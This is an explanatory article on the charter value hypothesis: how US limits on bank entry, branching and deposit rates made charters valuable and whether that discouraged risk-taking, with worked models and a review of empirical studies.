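# The charter value hypothesis: whether limited bank entry made banks take fewer risks

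## What is a bank charter worth, and why was it scarce?

A bank needs a government licence, called a charter, before it can take deposits. Where the government grants few charters, the banks that hold one face little competition and earn more than they could in an open market. They lose those earnings if they fail. According to the charter value hypothesis, banks therefore avoid risks that might cost them a valuable charter, but have less reason to do so once the charter has lost its value.

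The idea became prominent at the end of the 1980s, when economists were trying to explain why US banks and thrifts (savings-and-loan associations and similar lenders, which took savings deposits and made mostly home mortgages) had begun to fail in large numbers. In Keeley (1990), the article that later writers usually cite, Michael Keeley, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, argued that growing competition had eroded the value of bank charters and that banks had responded by taking more risk. If he was right, competition in banking gives customers cheaper loans and better deposit rates but also leads to more bank failures.

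### Deposits, capital and who bears the losses

A bank borrows from depositors and lends the money on. A small bank might have $100 million of loans, funded by $94 million from depositors and $6 million from its owners, which is the bank's capital. The bank owes its depositors fixed sums, many of them payable on demand, but the value of its loans can change, so its assets could become worth less than its deposits. *Bank Runs*, a paper from the Cato Institute, treats this risk as part of the ordinary business of banking.

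Capital absorbs losses first. If $4 million of loans go bad, the owners have $2 million left and the depositors lose nothing. If $20 million go bad, the owners lose everything and the bank still owes its depositors $14 million more than it has.

The owners do not have to cover that shortfall. Limited liability caps shareholders' losses at what they invested, so they lose $6 million whether the shortfall is $1 million or $50 million. Their gains are not capped, because depositors receive only the interest the bank promised and the owners keep whatever the loans earn beyond it. *Imperfect competition, risk taking, and regulation in banking* (Matutes and Vives, 2000) includes this asymmetry in its model of how competition for deposits affects banks' incentive to take risks.

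Depositors who stand to lose money have a reason to watch their bank, and can demand more interest from a risky one or leave. Before the 1930s they did this crudely. They couldn't tell sound banks from shaky ones, so they sometimes rushed to withdraw from all of them at once. About 9,000 US banks, roughly 30 percent of the total, failed in the early 1930s. In 1933 Congress set up federal deposit insurance, which guarantees depositors' money up to a limit if their bank fails. The limit rose from a temporary $2,500 in 1933 to $40,000 in 1974 and $100,000 in 1980 (Vaughan and Wheelock 2002, *Deposit Insurance Reform*).

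The guarantee of deposits ended the panics, but most depositors also stopped caring what the bank did with their money. A private insurer would have charged reckless customers more, as car insurers do, but the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) charged a flat percentage of deposits. A bank that financed speculative land deals paid the same premium as a bank of equal size that bought Treasury bills. This is a case of moral hazard, the incentive to take more risk when someone else bears part of the loss. Vaughan and Wheelock compare a bank's capital to the deductible on an insurance policy, because it is the part of the loss that the owners still bear. As capital shrinks towards zero, so does the amount the owners can lose on a bad bet.

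Regulators did not tie a bank's required capital to its size until the 1980s. According to *Regulation and Deregulation of the US Banking Industry* (Kroszner and Strahan, 2014), earlier rules typically required only a minimum amount of capital for a new charter, and by the early 1980s banks' capital had fallen to a historic low relative to their assets.

Congress knew about the danger in 1933. Eight states had created deposit insurance systems between 1907 and 1917, also with flat premiums, and all eight had collapsed by the end of the 1920s. The Roosevelt administration at first opposed a federal version. Congress responded by requiring examinations of insured banks and, according to Vaughan and Wheelock, by limiting entry, which let banks earn high profits and build up capital they would not want to lose. Their argument is about profits a bank has already earned and kept, whereas charter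 value depends on future profits.

### Putting a number on a charter

A bank's charter value is the present value of the rents it expects to earn for as long as it keeps its licence. Rents are profits above what a firm needs to stay in business, and in banking they usually come from limited competition. According to Furlong and Kwan's *Sources of Bank Charter Value* (2006), charter value is positive only if banks do something special compared with other financial firms and something limits entry. The rents can then come from deposits that pay less than market rates or from loans that earn more than their risk warrants.

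Suppose the bank in the example is the only one in its town, and can therefore pay depositors about one percentage point less than it would have to pay with a rival across the street. On $94 million of deposits that comes to roughly $1 million a year. A million dollars next year is worth less than a million today; at a discount rate of 10 percent it is worth about $909,000, and the million due the year after about $826,000. Adding up the whole endless series gives

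$1m/1.10 + $1m/1.10² + $1m/1.10³ + … = $1m/0.10 = $10 million.

The bank's accounts show owners with $6 million at stake. If failure would also cost them the charter, they have $16 million at stake.

A charter's value depends on the profits its owners expect in the future. Suppose the state announces that it will open the town to other banks in five years. The owners can now count on only five more payments of $1 million, which are worth about $3.8 million today. The charter loses more than three-fifths of its value on the day of the announcement, although the yearly rent has not changed. Charter value can therefore fall well before competition arrives, which complicates any attempt to match bank failures to the dates of laws.

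Researchers can't observe the $10 million of expected rents directly, so they infer it from share prices. The usual proxy is Tobin's q, the market value of a firm's assets divided by their book value. For a bank, researchers estimate the market value of assets by adding the stock-market value of its shares to the book value of what it owes. If investors value the example bank's shares at the full $16 million, q is (16 + 94)/100, or 1.10. Furlong and Kwan use a closely related ratio, the market value of the shares divided by the book value of the owners' equity. For the example bank, this is 16/6, or about 2.7. If a bank has no market power, either ratio should be about 1.

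These measures are rough. They require a share price, so studies tend to follow bank holding companies, which own banks and often have publicly traded shares. Book values also reflect what a bank paid for its assets, so q can change when old loans gain or lose value, even if the bank's rents stay the same. A high share price may also partly reflect efficient management or investors' belief that the government would rescue the bank.

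### How US law kept charters scarce

Long before deposit insurance, legislatures began rationing charters for a different reason, to raise money. States controlled bank charters from 1789 and collected fees, taxes and dividends from the banks they created. Kroszner and Strahan report that in the first third of the nineteenth century, banks supplied more than a tenth of state revenue in a dozen states, and most of it in Massachusetts and Delaware. States kept out banks chartered elsewhere because those banks paid them no charter fees. They also often confined a bank to one city or county, which created local monopolies whose rents the state could share. Some states passed "unit banking" laws that forbade branches altogether.

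Federal law later reinforced these barriers. The McFadden Act of 1927 confirmed the states' authority over branching by nationally chartered banks within their borders. Bankers then got around the restrictions by forming holding companies that owned separate banks in many states. In 1956, the Douglas Amendment barred a holding company from buying a bank outside its home state unless the other state allowed the purchase, and no state did. As late as 1970, only twelve states let banks branch freely within their borders. Into the early 1990s, Illinois prohibited banks from opening a branch within a certain distance of another bank's main office, a rule called "home office protection".

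New charters also became harder to get in the 1930s, as regulators limited them in areas that existing banks already served well. The economist Sam Peltzman estimated in 1965 that these rules had cut the rate at which new banks opened by at least half. James Saxon, who became Comptroller of the Currency (the federal official who charters national banks) in late 1961, was more willing to grant charters. From 1962 to 1983, new banks opened at about the same rate, relative to the number of existing banks, as they had between 1921 and 1935.

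Congress also curbed competition over price. The Banking Act of 1933 banned interest on demand deposits, or ordinary checking accounts, and directed the Federal Reserve to cap interest on savings and time deposits, which it did through Regulation Q. Both measures reflected a popular theory that banks had bid too much for deposits in the 1920s and then bought bad securities to cover the cost. New York's banking superintendent, Joseph Broderick, said in 1934 that "we want no competition on the basis of interest rates". In *The Uncertain Course of Bank Deregulation* (1981), the Stanford law professor Kenneth Scott described the outcome as a buyers' cartel for deposits.

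The value of these restrictions to banks is less clear than the statutes suggest. In an old joke, bankers followed a 3-6-3 rule: take deposits at 3 percent, lend at 6, and be on the golf course by 3 o'clock. In *The 3-6-3 Rule*, Walter (2006) accepts that considerable evidence supports this picture of a sleepy, sheltered industry, but points out that the restrictions often did not bind, or that banks and their competitors got around them. Regulation Q is the clearest example. Its cap on savings deposits was 2½ percent both in 1936, when Treasury bills generally paid less than ¼ percent, and in 1955, when they paid 1¾ percent (Federal Reserve History, *Interest Rate Controls (Regulation Q)*, 2025). A cap that far above market rates constrained few banks, so Regulation Q can have produced little in rents for its first thirty years or so, and most of whatever charter value existed must have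 come from the limits on entry and branching. Once market rates rose past the caps in the late 1960s, banks began to compete for deposits by giving away toasters and umbrellas and pricing services below cost, which reduced their gain from the caps.

### How the protections went

Inflation did more than any reformer to end the caps on deposit interest rates. It drove market rates to 10 percent and later towards 20, and many savers moved their money from capped accounts to money market mutual funds. These funds invest in short-term securities, and they paid a market return while letting customers write cheques. The Heritage Foundation's *The Case for Banking Deregulation* put the money in them at $4 billion in 1978 and $185 billion at the end of 1981. Savings banks had meanwhile devised the NOW account, a savings account with cheque-like withdrawals, to get round the ban on paying interest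 on checking balances.

In 1980, Congress passed the Depository Institutions Deregulation and Monetary Control Act, which set a timetable for removing the caps on interest rates for savings and time deposits by 1986, allowed NOW accounts nationwide, and raised the deposit insurance ceiling to $100,000. The Garn-St Germain Act of 1982 sped up deregulation by letting banks and thrifts offer one type of account at market rates immediately. The Comptroller's office also adopted an openly pro-competitive policy on new charters in 1980, partly at Congress's urging, according to the FDIC's *Banking Legislation and Regulation*.

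The geographic limits ended more slowly, state by state. In 1978 Maine offered to admit holding companies from any state that would admit Maine's banks in return. No other state passed a similar law until Alaska and New York did in 1982, but by 1992 every state except Hawaii had done so. Between 1970 and 1994, 38 states also relaxed their rules on branching within the state. The Riegle-Neal Act of 1994 then opened the way to interstate banking and branching across the country.

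### Fifty years of quiet

US bank failures rose from 246 between 1940 and 1979 to 1,086 between 1980 and 1989. Keeley (1988), in *Deposit insurance, risk, and market power in banking*, the working-paper version of the 1990 article, starts from this contrast. Flat-rate deposit insurance had given banks an incentive to take risks since the 1930s, yet the system had worked remarkably well for most of its fifty years. This raises the question of why serious trouble began only in the early 1980s.

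Moral hazard alone cannot explain the change, because it was constant. Many other things changed at about the same time. Insurance coverage more than doubled in 1980, and Vaughan and Wheelock suspect that the higher ceiling contributed to the failures that followed. Interest rates rose steeply enough to wipe out the combined capital of the thrift industry. The Minneapolis Fed's *A Case for Reforming Federal Deposit Insurance* blamed Congress and the regulators for loosening the rules on banks while leaving the insurance system unchanged.

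Competition can also cause more banks to fail without making them take more risks, because some can no longer cover their costs. Scott expected this in 1981. He projected the banking structure of California, which had long allowed statewide branching, onto the whole country and estimated that the United States needed about 2,000 commercial banks, when it had 14,000. He expected many of the others to disappear because they were inefficient or poorly diversified. If they failed instead of merging, the insurance funds would have to pay.

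Keeley argued that competition had lowered charter values and that banks, with less to lose, had bought riskier assets and reduced their capital. Keeley tested this claim on 85 large bank holding companies from 1970 to 1986.

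## How can future profits stop a bank from gambling?

Before the mid-1980s, economists usually modelled an insured bank over a single period. In these models, a bank that pays a flat premium for deposit insurance should take as much risk as its supervisor allows, because the owners keep the gains and the insurer covers the losses. The models left out what happens to the owners after that period.

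*Deregulation and bank financial policy* (Marcus, 1984) pointed out that an insolvent bank also loses its charter. Owners might therefore do best by avoiding risk altogether if the charter is valuable, but would still want as much risk as possible if it is nearly worthless. The paper warned that deregulation could lead to more insolvencies by easing entry and making charters less valuable, unless governments offset this with other policies.

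Ritchken, Thomson and colleagues (1991), in *On Flexibility, Capital Structure, and Investment Decisions for the Insured Bank*, treated Marcus's model as a special case of their own and described the trade-off in terms of options. The owners hold a claim on the charter that pays only if the bank passes its next audit, so it is worth most when the bank is safe. Deposit insurance also gives them the right to leave the insurer with a bank whose assets no longer cover its deposits, and this right is worth most when the assets are volatile.

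Marcus set the charter's value at a fixed fraction of deposits. Suarez (1994), in *Closure Rules, Market Power and Risk-Taking in a Dynamic Model*, objected that this assumes a value that needs to be explained. A charter is worth the profits it will bring, which depend partly on how the bank behaves. Suarez therefore worked out the bank's value and its choice of risk together, over an unlimited number of periods.

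### A choice the bank makes every year

*Liberalization, Moral Hazard in Banking, and Prudential Regulation* (Hellmann, Murdock and Stiglitz, 2000) presents a simpler model of this kind. Each year, every bank offers depositors an interest rate, takes in deposits and chooses between two investments. The prudent asset pays its return with certainty. The gamble pays more with probability θ, but otherwise pays too little to cover the deposits. On average, the gamble returns less than the prudent asset. The supervisor cannot fully observe how banks invest, but inspects their accounts at the end of the year and revokes the charter of any bank that cannot repay its depositors in full. The surviving banks face the same choice the next year.

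Suppose a bank has $100 of deposits and, for simplicity, no capital. It will owe its depositors $105 at the end of the year. The prudent asset will be worth $106, which leaves a profit, π, of $1. The gamble will be worth $111 with probability 1/2 and, say, $80 otherwise. Its average value is $95.50, which is $10.50 less than the prudent asset's value.

But the gamble is better for the owners. If it succeeds, they keep $6, or 5 + π. If it fails, they get nothing, and the insurer has to cover the missing $25. Their average profit from gambling is $3, which is $2 more than the $1 they would earn from prudence. The gamble costs the insurer $12.50 on average. In a one-period model, the bank would therefore gamble.

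A bank that expects to be in business next year has more to consider. Let δ, the discount factor, be the value today of a dollar due in a year, and set it at 0.9. If the bank is always prudent, its charter value V (Hellmann and colleagues call it franchise value) is

V = π + δπ + δ²π + … = π/(1 − δ),

or $10 when π is $1. This sum includes the current year's profit, which the bank collects before any closure. What it would lose by failing is the part that starts next year, δV, or $9.

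Now compare a bank that always gambles. It makes an average profit of G = θ(5 + π) in each year that it is open, but has only a probability θ of reaching the next year, so its stream of profits is worth G/(1 − δθ). Prudence is at least as good if

π/(1 − δ) ≥ G/(1 − δθ).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δθ, which equals (1 − δ) + δ(1 − θ), turns this into

G − π ≤ δ(1 − θ)V.

This is the no-gambling condition. Bizzotto (2016) sets it out in much the same way in *Hellmann, Murdock and Stiglitz (2000)*, a lecture note for a banking course. The left side is the owners' gain this year from gambling, and the right side is their expected loss, which is the probability of failure times the value of the charter from next year on.

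| Yearly profit π | Charter value V | Gain from gambling | Expected loss | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1.00 | $10 | $2.00 | $4.50 | Prudent |
| $0.50 | $5 | $2.25 | $2.25 | Indifferent |
| $0.30 | $3 | $2.35 | $1.35 | Gamble |

Lower profits make gambling more attractive to the bank because its charter is worth less and because it gives up less this year by abandoning the prudent asset.

The condition is equivalent to (1 − θ)V ≥ 5θ. The bank stays prudent if its chance of failing, times the whole charter value, is at least its chance of winning, times the $5 of extra winnings. With even odds, a charter worth $5 is enough. If the gamble succeeds nine times in ten and still pays the extra $5, the charter must be worth $45. A charter is therefore a much weaker deterrent to a gamble that rarely fails than to one that fails half the time and pays the same extra winnings. The gamble that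 succeeds nine times in ten is still a bad investment overall if the bad year leaves less than $61 of the original $100.

A bank's patience, measured by δ, matters as much as its profit. If δ is 0.75 instead of 0.9, the $1 a year is worth only $4 in total, and the same bank gambles. Hellmann and colleagues show that as δ approaches 1, a bank will stay prudent on almost any positive margin, because no single year's winnings can make up for losing the profits from all later years.

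### Why competition thins the margin

In the example, the bank earns 6 percent on its assets and chooses to pay 5 percent on its deposits. A higher rate would attract more deposits, but the bank would also have to pay it on the deposits it already has. The number of new deposits would depend on how easily customers switch between banks.

Economists measure this by the elasticity of deposits, ε: the percentage by which a bank's deposits grow when it raises its rate by 1 percent, for example from 5 percent to 5.05 percent. If α is the return on the prudent asset, Hellmann and colleagues find that prudent banks, each setting its rate with an eye to the others, all end up paying

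r = αε/(1 + ε).

With α at 6 percent and an elasticity of 5, the deposit rate is 5 percent and the margin is $1, as in the example. At an elasticity of 11, the rate rises to 5.5 percent and the margin falls to the threshold of $0.50. At 19, banks pay 5.7 percent and earn $0.30. As the elasticity grows without limit, the margin approaches zero. The threshold stays the same, so once the elasticity passes 11, banks would rather gamble at the rate that prudent banks would choose. Beyond that point, in the model's only equilibrium where all banks act alike, they all gamble and hold no capital.

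The temptation to gamble can begin a little earlier. A bank with a margin of exactly $0.50 is indifferent between the two investments for the deposits it already has. But if it intends to gamble, each further $100 of deposits brings in an average of $2.75 this year, compared with $0.50 if it invests prudently, so it has a reason to outbid its rivals for deposits and grow quickly. For this reason, Hellmann and colleagues suggest limiting how fast banks may grow. They also use the point to argue for combining capital requirements with ceilings on deposit rates.

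In their model, limiting the number of banks raises the margin, and with it the charter value, much as making customers less willing to switch does. Without a legal limit, new banks enter as long as a charter is worth more than the cost of setting up. If opening a bank costs $3 per $100 of deposits, entry can drive charter value down to $3, and in the example all the banks then gamble. Hellmann and colleagues point out that the government could prevent this with a licence fee. In the example, a $2 fee would stop entry once charter value had fallen to $5, the least that keeps the banks prudent.

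The timing of reform also matters, because charter value falls as soon as a government announces future competition. In *Franchise Value and the Dynamics of Financial Liberalization*, Hellmann, Murdock and Stiglitz (1999) argued that the risk of gambling can be greatest early in a gradual liberalisation, while banks are still short of capital. They concluded that a government planning to loosen its rules should first tighten them for a while.

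### All or nothing

A bank that can choose only one of two assets must go to one extreme or the other. A real bank can put any share of its money into risky loans, but in several models a bank with that freedom still goes to an extreme, instead of taking slightly more risk when its charter value falls slightly. Economists call this a "bang-bang" result, and it is clearest for a bank whose current profits have disappeared.

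Suppose two banks have accounts that look identical today. Each would earn nothing this year on the prudent asset and an average of $2.50 by gambling. One expects its market to recover and its charter to be worth $10 next year, so gambling carries an expected loss of 0.9 × 1/2 × $10, or $4.50. That is more than the $2.50 gain, so the bank plays safe. The other expects its charter to be worth only $3, so it gambles because its expected loss is only $1.35.

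Gan (2004), in *Banking market structure and financial stability*, derives the result for a bank that can choose any degree of risk. The model resembles Marcus's. The bank earns no rents on its existing assets but collects a prize, representing profitable future lending opportunities, if it is still solvent at the end of the period. More volatile assets make the insurance more valuable to the owners but lower their chance of collecting the prize. For any given volatility, the owners would prefer less risk if the prize is above a certain size and more risk if it is below that size.

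Because the cut-off rises with volatility, the owners' best choice is either the least risk or the most. For a bank with $100 of assets and $94 of deposits, Gan's formula puts the cut-off at about $3.70 when asset volatility is 5 percent and about $14 when it is 10 percent. If the prize is $10, the owners want less risk at 5 percent volatility and more at 10 percent. Reducing risk lowers the cut-off, which gives them more reason to reduce risk again, while adding risk raises the cut-off and gives them more reason to add to it. In the same paper, Gan tests this prediction on Texas thrifts during the state's real estate collapse in the 1980s.

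Suarez reaches a similar result when the bank does earn current rents. In the model, a bank can stay at the safe end for years while its charter loses value, showing no sign of trouble, until a small further change in competition, regulation or interest rates moves it to the risky end. Suarez thought this could explain why so many US banks ran into difficulty so suddenly in the 1980s. Because banks differ in their local market power, they would not all switch at once, so the industry as a whole might change more smoothly than any one bank.

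The bang-bang result is less secure than the no-gambling condition. Ritchken and colleagues found that it can break down when a bank can change its investments before the next audit. In their example, a bank has $100 of assets, $99 of deposits and a charter worth 6 percent of its deposits, and risky assets gain or lose 20 percent in each of two periods. The owners' stake is worth $13.47 if the bank puts either everything or nothing at risk at the start, but $13.71 if it puts seven-eighths at risk. Seven-eighths is the most the bank can risk and still have a chance to recover if the first bet fails, because it would have $82.50 left, and a 20 percent gain on the whole sum would bring it back to exactly $99.

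A bank may also choose an intermediate level of risk if its probability of survival falls faster and faster as it reaches for higher-yielding loans. Duque Gabriel, Li and Uppal (2025) model such a bank in *The Deposit Franchise and the Risk-Taking Channel of Monetary Policy* and find that it lowers its risk smoothly as its margin on deposits grows.

The two models also have opposite predictions about interest rates. A higher market rate makes banks riskier in Suarez's model, because future profits are worth less today, but safer in Duque Gabriel and colleagues' model, where banks pass on only a fraction of any rise to depositors. For example, a bank that pays depositors 40 percent of the market rate has a margin of 0.6 percentage points when that rate is 1 percent and 3 points when it is 5 percent. Whether higher rates raise or lower charter value therefore depends on how much of the increase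 depositors receive.

### What has to hold for the threat to work

The argument depends on a failed bank losing its charter. Hellmann and colleagues assume that the supervisor closes every insolvent bank at the end of the year, but supervisors sometimes let such a bank keep operating, a practice known as forbearance. If they closed only four failed banks in ten and let the rest keep their future profits, the expected loss for the bank earning $1 a year would drop from $4.50 to $1.80. That is less than the $2 gain, so the bank would gamble even though its charter was worth as much as before.

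Suarez finds that a milder concession, letting the owners of a failed bank put in new money and keep the charter, also stops the threat of closure from disciplining the bank. The owners can cover a small shortfall and carry on, or walk away from a large one, so they never lose more than the charter is worth.

Future profits discourage gambling only if the people who choose the risk would also lose the charter. In large banks managers make the decisions, and Gan notes that some are more cautious than their shareholders would like, while bad managers may take big risks in the hope of passing for good ones. If the bank's borrowers decide how risky their projects are, less competition can make loans riskier. Whoever decides must also care about later years, because a manager who expects to leave before the gamble goes wrong behaves like an owner with a low δ.

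The model also assumes, less obviously, that a bank that gambles and wins gets a one-off payment and then goes back to earning π, the same as if it hadn't gambled. Suppose instead that a win also doubled the charter's value, from $10 to $20, perhaps because the bank could use the money to take over its rivals. That would add 0.9 × 1/2 × $10, or $4.50, to the $2 gain from gambling. The total of $6.50 would exceed the expected loss of $4.50, so the bank would gamble. Large future profits therefore encourage risk, instead of deterring it, when a firm has to win the gamble to get them rather than just survive to keep them.

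Prudent banks in the model never fail, but real ones sometimes do. *Competition and risk taking in banking* (Arping, 2019) presents a model in which thinner margins bring banks closer to failure, which can make them more careful. More banks still fail, because the direct effect of lower margins always outweighs the extra care.

The result does not require deposit insurance. Hellmann and colleagues include it because they consider it realistic, but they state that their qualitative results hold without it, as they show in a working-paper version. In their model, depositors hand over their money before the bank chooses its investments. Uninsured depositors who suspect a gamble can demand a higher rate, but this reduces the bank's margin on the prudent asset and so gives it less reason to choose that asset. Using a different model, Matutes and Vives similarly conclude that even uninsured banks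 pay more for deposits than is good for society when competition is fierce and bank failures are costly to the rest of the economy.

Hellmann and colleagues observe that countries without formal deposit insurance have also had banking crises, but depositors there may have expected the government to rescue them anyway, so these cases are hard to interpret.

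## Did large US banks take more risk as their charters lost value?

Keeley first tested whether competition had lowered the charter values of the 85 bank holding companies, as measured by Tobin's q, and then whether companies with less valuable charters took more risk.

The companies' average q fell sharply during the 1970s and had recovered only partly by the mid-1980s. Keeley tested whether competition was responsible by relating q to the states' rules on branching. According to Furlong and Kwan's summary of the results, q tended to fall when a state made it easier for banks to branch within its borders, but easing the rules on entry from other states had no statistically significant effect.

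The interstate result may be weak evidence about competition. Interstate entry began to spread only in 1982, and the sample ends in 1986. Laws allowing interstate entry also gave shareholders a possible gain, because an outside company might now buy their bank. Furlong and Kwan (2005), in *Market-to-Book, Charter Value, and Bank Risk-Taking*, raise this possibility about the Riegle-Neal Act of 1994.

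For the second step, Keeley used two measures of risk. One was the interest rate a company paid on large certificates of deposit, which are fixed-term deposits of $100,000 or more. Deposit insurance did not cover amounts above its ceiling, so the rate should reflect how risky the holders thought the bank was. The other was capital as a share of assets, both at market value. Companies with a higher q paid lower rates on their certificates and had more capital relative to assets, as the hypothesis predicts.

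Part of the capital result, though, follows from how the ratio is calculated. The earlier example bank, with its $10 million charter, has shares worth $16 million and a q of 1.10, so its capital ratio at market value is 16/110, or 14.5 percent. If the charter becomes worthless, the shares are worth $6 million, q is 1.00 and the capital ratio is 6 percent. The owners have less to lose, but the bank hasn't done anything differently. A lower ratio therefore doesn't show by itself that a bank decided to operate with less capital.

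Keeley's evidence also fits the wave of failures only loosely. Most of the decline in q came in the 1970s, and failures were still rising in the mid-1980s, when q had partly recovered. A delay is plausible because risky loans can take years to go bad. But the companies in the sample were large, and most of the banks that failed were small. Park and Peristiani, in *Are Bank Shareholders Enemies of Regulators or a Potential Source of Market Discipline?*, followed 337 publicly traded bank holding companies from 1986 to 1992, and only three failed. Studies of such companies can explain the failures only if small banks, whose shares rarely trade, responded to competition in the same way.

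### Did the pattern hold in other years?

Demsetz, Saidenberg and Strahan (1996), in *Banks with Something to Lose*, repeated the second step with data from 1986 to 1994. Their sample of more than 100 companies held just under half of all US banking assets. They measured risk by how much a company's share price moved from week to week, which should reflect the combined risk of its loans, borrowing and derivatives. They measured q at the start of each year and risk over the following months, and controlled for the company's size and for income growth in the states where it operated.

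The average q was 1.02, so the typical charter was worth 2 percent of a bank's assets. Each additional percentage point of charter value was associated with about 3.6 percent less risk. By this estimate, a company whose charter was worth 5 percent of its assets had about 18 percent less risk than a similar company with a worthless charter. Demsetz and colleagues also compared each company only with itself in other years, which removes lasting differences between companies, such as habitually cautious management. The effect was then slightly smaller, at 2.9 percent per point.

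They then looked at balance sheets to see how the companies with valuable charters had reduced their risk. These companies had more capital and had spread their loans more evenly across business, real estate, consumer and other lending. They had not cut back on total lending or on business loans. The difference in capital was modest. An extra five percentage points of q would raise the ratio of capital to assets, at book value, from the sample's average of 6 percent to about 6.4 percent.

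Demsetz and colleagues found that a higher q went with about the same reduction in risks that all banks share as in risks specific to one company. They compared the two because owners might have less reason to avoid shared risks, since the government is more likely to step in when many banks are in trouble at once.

Other samples gave less regular results. *Banks' changing incentives and opportunities for risk taking* (Galloway, Lee and Roden, 1997) covered 1977 to 1994. Banks with valuable charters limited their risk throughout, but those with low charter values took significantly more risk only from around 1983 into the early 1990s. A low charter value alone was apparently not enough to make banks take more risk. They may also have needed the opportunity, which the Garn-St Germain Act may have provided when it loosened the rules in 1982, though many other things changed in those years.

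Saunders and Wilson (2001), in *An Analysis of Bank Charter Value and Its Risk-Constraining Incentives*, found that the link between charter value and capital depended on the business cycle. In an expansion, investors expect banks to grow, so charter values rise, and the banks with the highest values can most easily raise new capital. Charter value and capital then rise together, but not necessarily because banks fear losing their charters. In a contraction, the relationship may reverse.

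Saunders and Wilson also present evidence that charter value can come from high-risk activities. A bank whose charter value comes from such activities can't protect it just by taking less risk, because giving up the risky business would also reduce the charter's value. But in the simple model of a bank choosing between a prudent asset and a gamble, the rents come entirely from the prudent asset.

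### Shareholders or managers?

Keeley's explanation assumes that banks act in their shareholders' interests. In *Corporate Control, Portfolio Choice, and the Decline of Banking*, Gorton and Rosen (1992) agreed that competition from outside the industry had made banks less profitable and riskier. But they argued that entrenched managers were a better explanation for the banks' behaviour than deposit insurance.

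In Gorton and Rosen's model, shareholders in a declining industry prefer safe assets. A good manager can still find profitable loans, but a bad one can't, and makes risky loans to look like a good manager. How much risk managers can take against shareholders' wishes depends on how much of the bank they own. Those with few shares have little protection against dismissal by the other shareholders, while those with a very large stake bear much of any loss themselves. Managers in between should take the most excessive risks, because they own enough to keep their jobs but not enough to share the other owners' interests. Risk should therefore rise and then fall as managers' ownership increases, and they found a pattern of this kind.

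Higher profits might have helped in this case too, because managers in the model behave this way only when the industry is doing badly. But shareholders with better control over their managers could have stopped this behavior without protection from competition.

In *Agency Problems and Risk Taking at Banks* (1997), Demsetz, Saidenberg and Strahan tested the two explanations together on 367 companies from 1991 to 1995. Even after controlling for the shares held by managers and directors, they found that a one-standard-deviation increase in q (0.04) was associated with 7.4 percent less risk.

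Insiders' shareholdings mattered only at companies with below-median q. Among these, companies whose insiders owned some shares took about 20 percent more risk than those whose insiders owned none. Demsetz and colleagues infer that shareholders of these companies wanted more risk and that managers without shares held back, perhaps because they feared for their jobs. At companies with a high q, both groups had reason to be careful. This supports Keeley's view that shareholders want more risk when a charter is worth little.

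Among the low-q companies, risk fell again once insiders owned more than 40 percent, which looks more like Gorton and Rosen's pattern. But most companies with such concentrated ownership were small, and their owners may have been cautious because so much of their wealth was in one bank. When Demsetz and colleagues dropped companies with less than $250 million of assets, the differences between ownership levels were no longer statistically significant. They also warn that their results come from relatively calm years and may apply less strongly to the 1980s, which Gorton and Rosen were trying to explain.

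### When do shareholders gain from more risk?

Park and Peristiani asked how close to failure a bank must be before its shareholders benefit from further risk. If shareholders weigh the value of the charter against the right to leave losses with the insurer, q should fall as a safe bank's probability of failure rises, but increase with that probability once a bank is in serious trouble. Shareholders begin to benefit from further risk at the point where q stops falling and starts to rise.

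They estimated each bank's probability of failure from its capital, bad loans, earnings and other financial ratios, and the record of roughly 1,200 bank failures from 1985 to 1992. They then averaged the probabilities across each holding company's banks and fitted a curve relating this average to q, without fixing the curve's shape in advance.

The curve turned upwards at a failure probability of about 17 percent a year. Only about 3 percent of the observations lay beyond that point, and the median company had a failure probability of 0.56 percent. The turning point was higher for companies that relied more on core deposits, such as checking accounts and small savings accounts. This fits the theory, because core deposits are a source of charter value. With quarterly data the turning point was about 11 percent. Park and Peristiani attribute the difference to how failures are counted in quarterly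 data.

They conclude that shareholders were mostly on the regulators' side, even in a bad period for banks. But the few who weren't could still have affected the number of failures. In 1988, one of the worst years, 198 of about 12,000 banks in their failure data failed, or 1.6 percent. At that rate, serious gambling by a few percent of banks could account for many of the failures, although the 3 percent comes from a sample of large companies.

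The upward bend rests on few observations, since about nine in ten had a failure probability below 4 percent. Removing any single observation did not change the curve's overall shape. A more serious problem is that the curve describes how investors valued banks, not what the banks chose to do. When a bank's failure probability rises and its q falls, shareholders may value it less because it took risks or because they learned that it had lost money.

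### What else moves q?

Gan gives several reasons why q is a poor measure of charter value for this purpose. A bank's market value consists of the book value of its assets, the rents on those assets, the value of its future opportunities and the value of the government guarantee. The rents and opportunities make up the charter value, but q also includes the guarantee. Two banks could both have a q of 1.04, one because its charter is worth 4 percent of its assets and the other because its charter is worth 1 percent and its guarantee 3 percent.

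The guarantee is worth most to the riskiest banks, so it raises their q and makes it harder to find that a high q goes with low risk, as Demsetz and colleagues point out in their 1997 paper. This objection therefore doesn't undermine their results or Keeley's, and the true relationship may be stronger than the estimates. Park and Peristiani avoid the problem with a curve meant to capture both the charter and the guarantee.

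Bad loans create a bias in the opposite direction. If a local recession makes borrowers default, the bank's earnings and share price fall, which lowers q. Its capital also shrinks, its share price may become more volatile, and holders of its large certificates of deposit may demand more interest. The bank then has a low q and high risk even if its managers have not chosen to take new risks. All the main findings are exposed to this problem to some degree, including Keeley's result for certificates of deposit.

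Some later studies reduce this problem. Park and Peristiani allow for delinquent loans that a bank has not yet covered with reserves. Demsetz and colleagues measure q at the start of the year, which helps less because a bank in trouble in January is often still in trouble in December. In their 1997 study, they also used each company's q from the start of the sample to predict its risk in every later year, and the basic results held. A single bad year is unlikely to explain that, but banks that were weak throughout the sample could.

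The finding about loan diversification is the least exposed to this problem, since defaults don't in themselves spread a bank's lending more evenly. The estimated effect is also small. Demsetz and colleagues (1996) used an index on which a bank with equal amounts in all four loan categories scores 0.25 and a bank with only one kind of loan scores 1. A rise of five percentage points in q would lower the average score from 0.33 to about 0.32.

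Risk measures based on share prices have a further problem. Gan points out that shares tend to become more volatile after their price falls, so a low q and high volatility can occur together whatever the bank does. Borrowing makes this problem worse for banks. Suppose two banks each have $100 million of assets and $94 million of deposits, but one bank's charter is worth $5 million and the other's is worthless. Their shares are worth $11 million and $6 million. A loan loss of $1 million reduces the value of the first bank's shares by 9 percent and the second's by 17 percent, although their loans are identical.

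If the charter's value held steady, the first bank's shares would be about 45 percent less volatile. Demsetz and colleagues found a difference of 18 percent for the same gap in charter value, so arithmetic alone could produce their main result. Their adjustment for capital does not solve this problem, because both banks have $6 million of capital on their books. The results for book capital and loan diversification do not depend on share-price volatility, and neither do the interest rates on certificates of deposit in Keeley's study.

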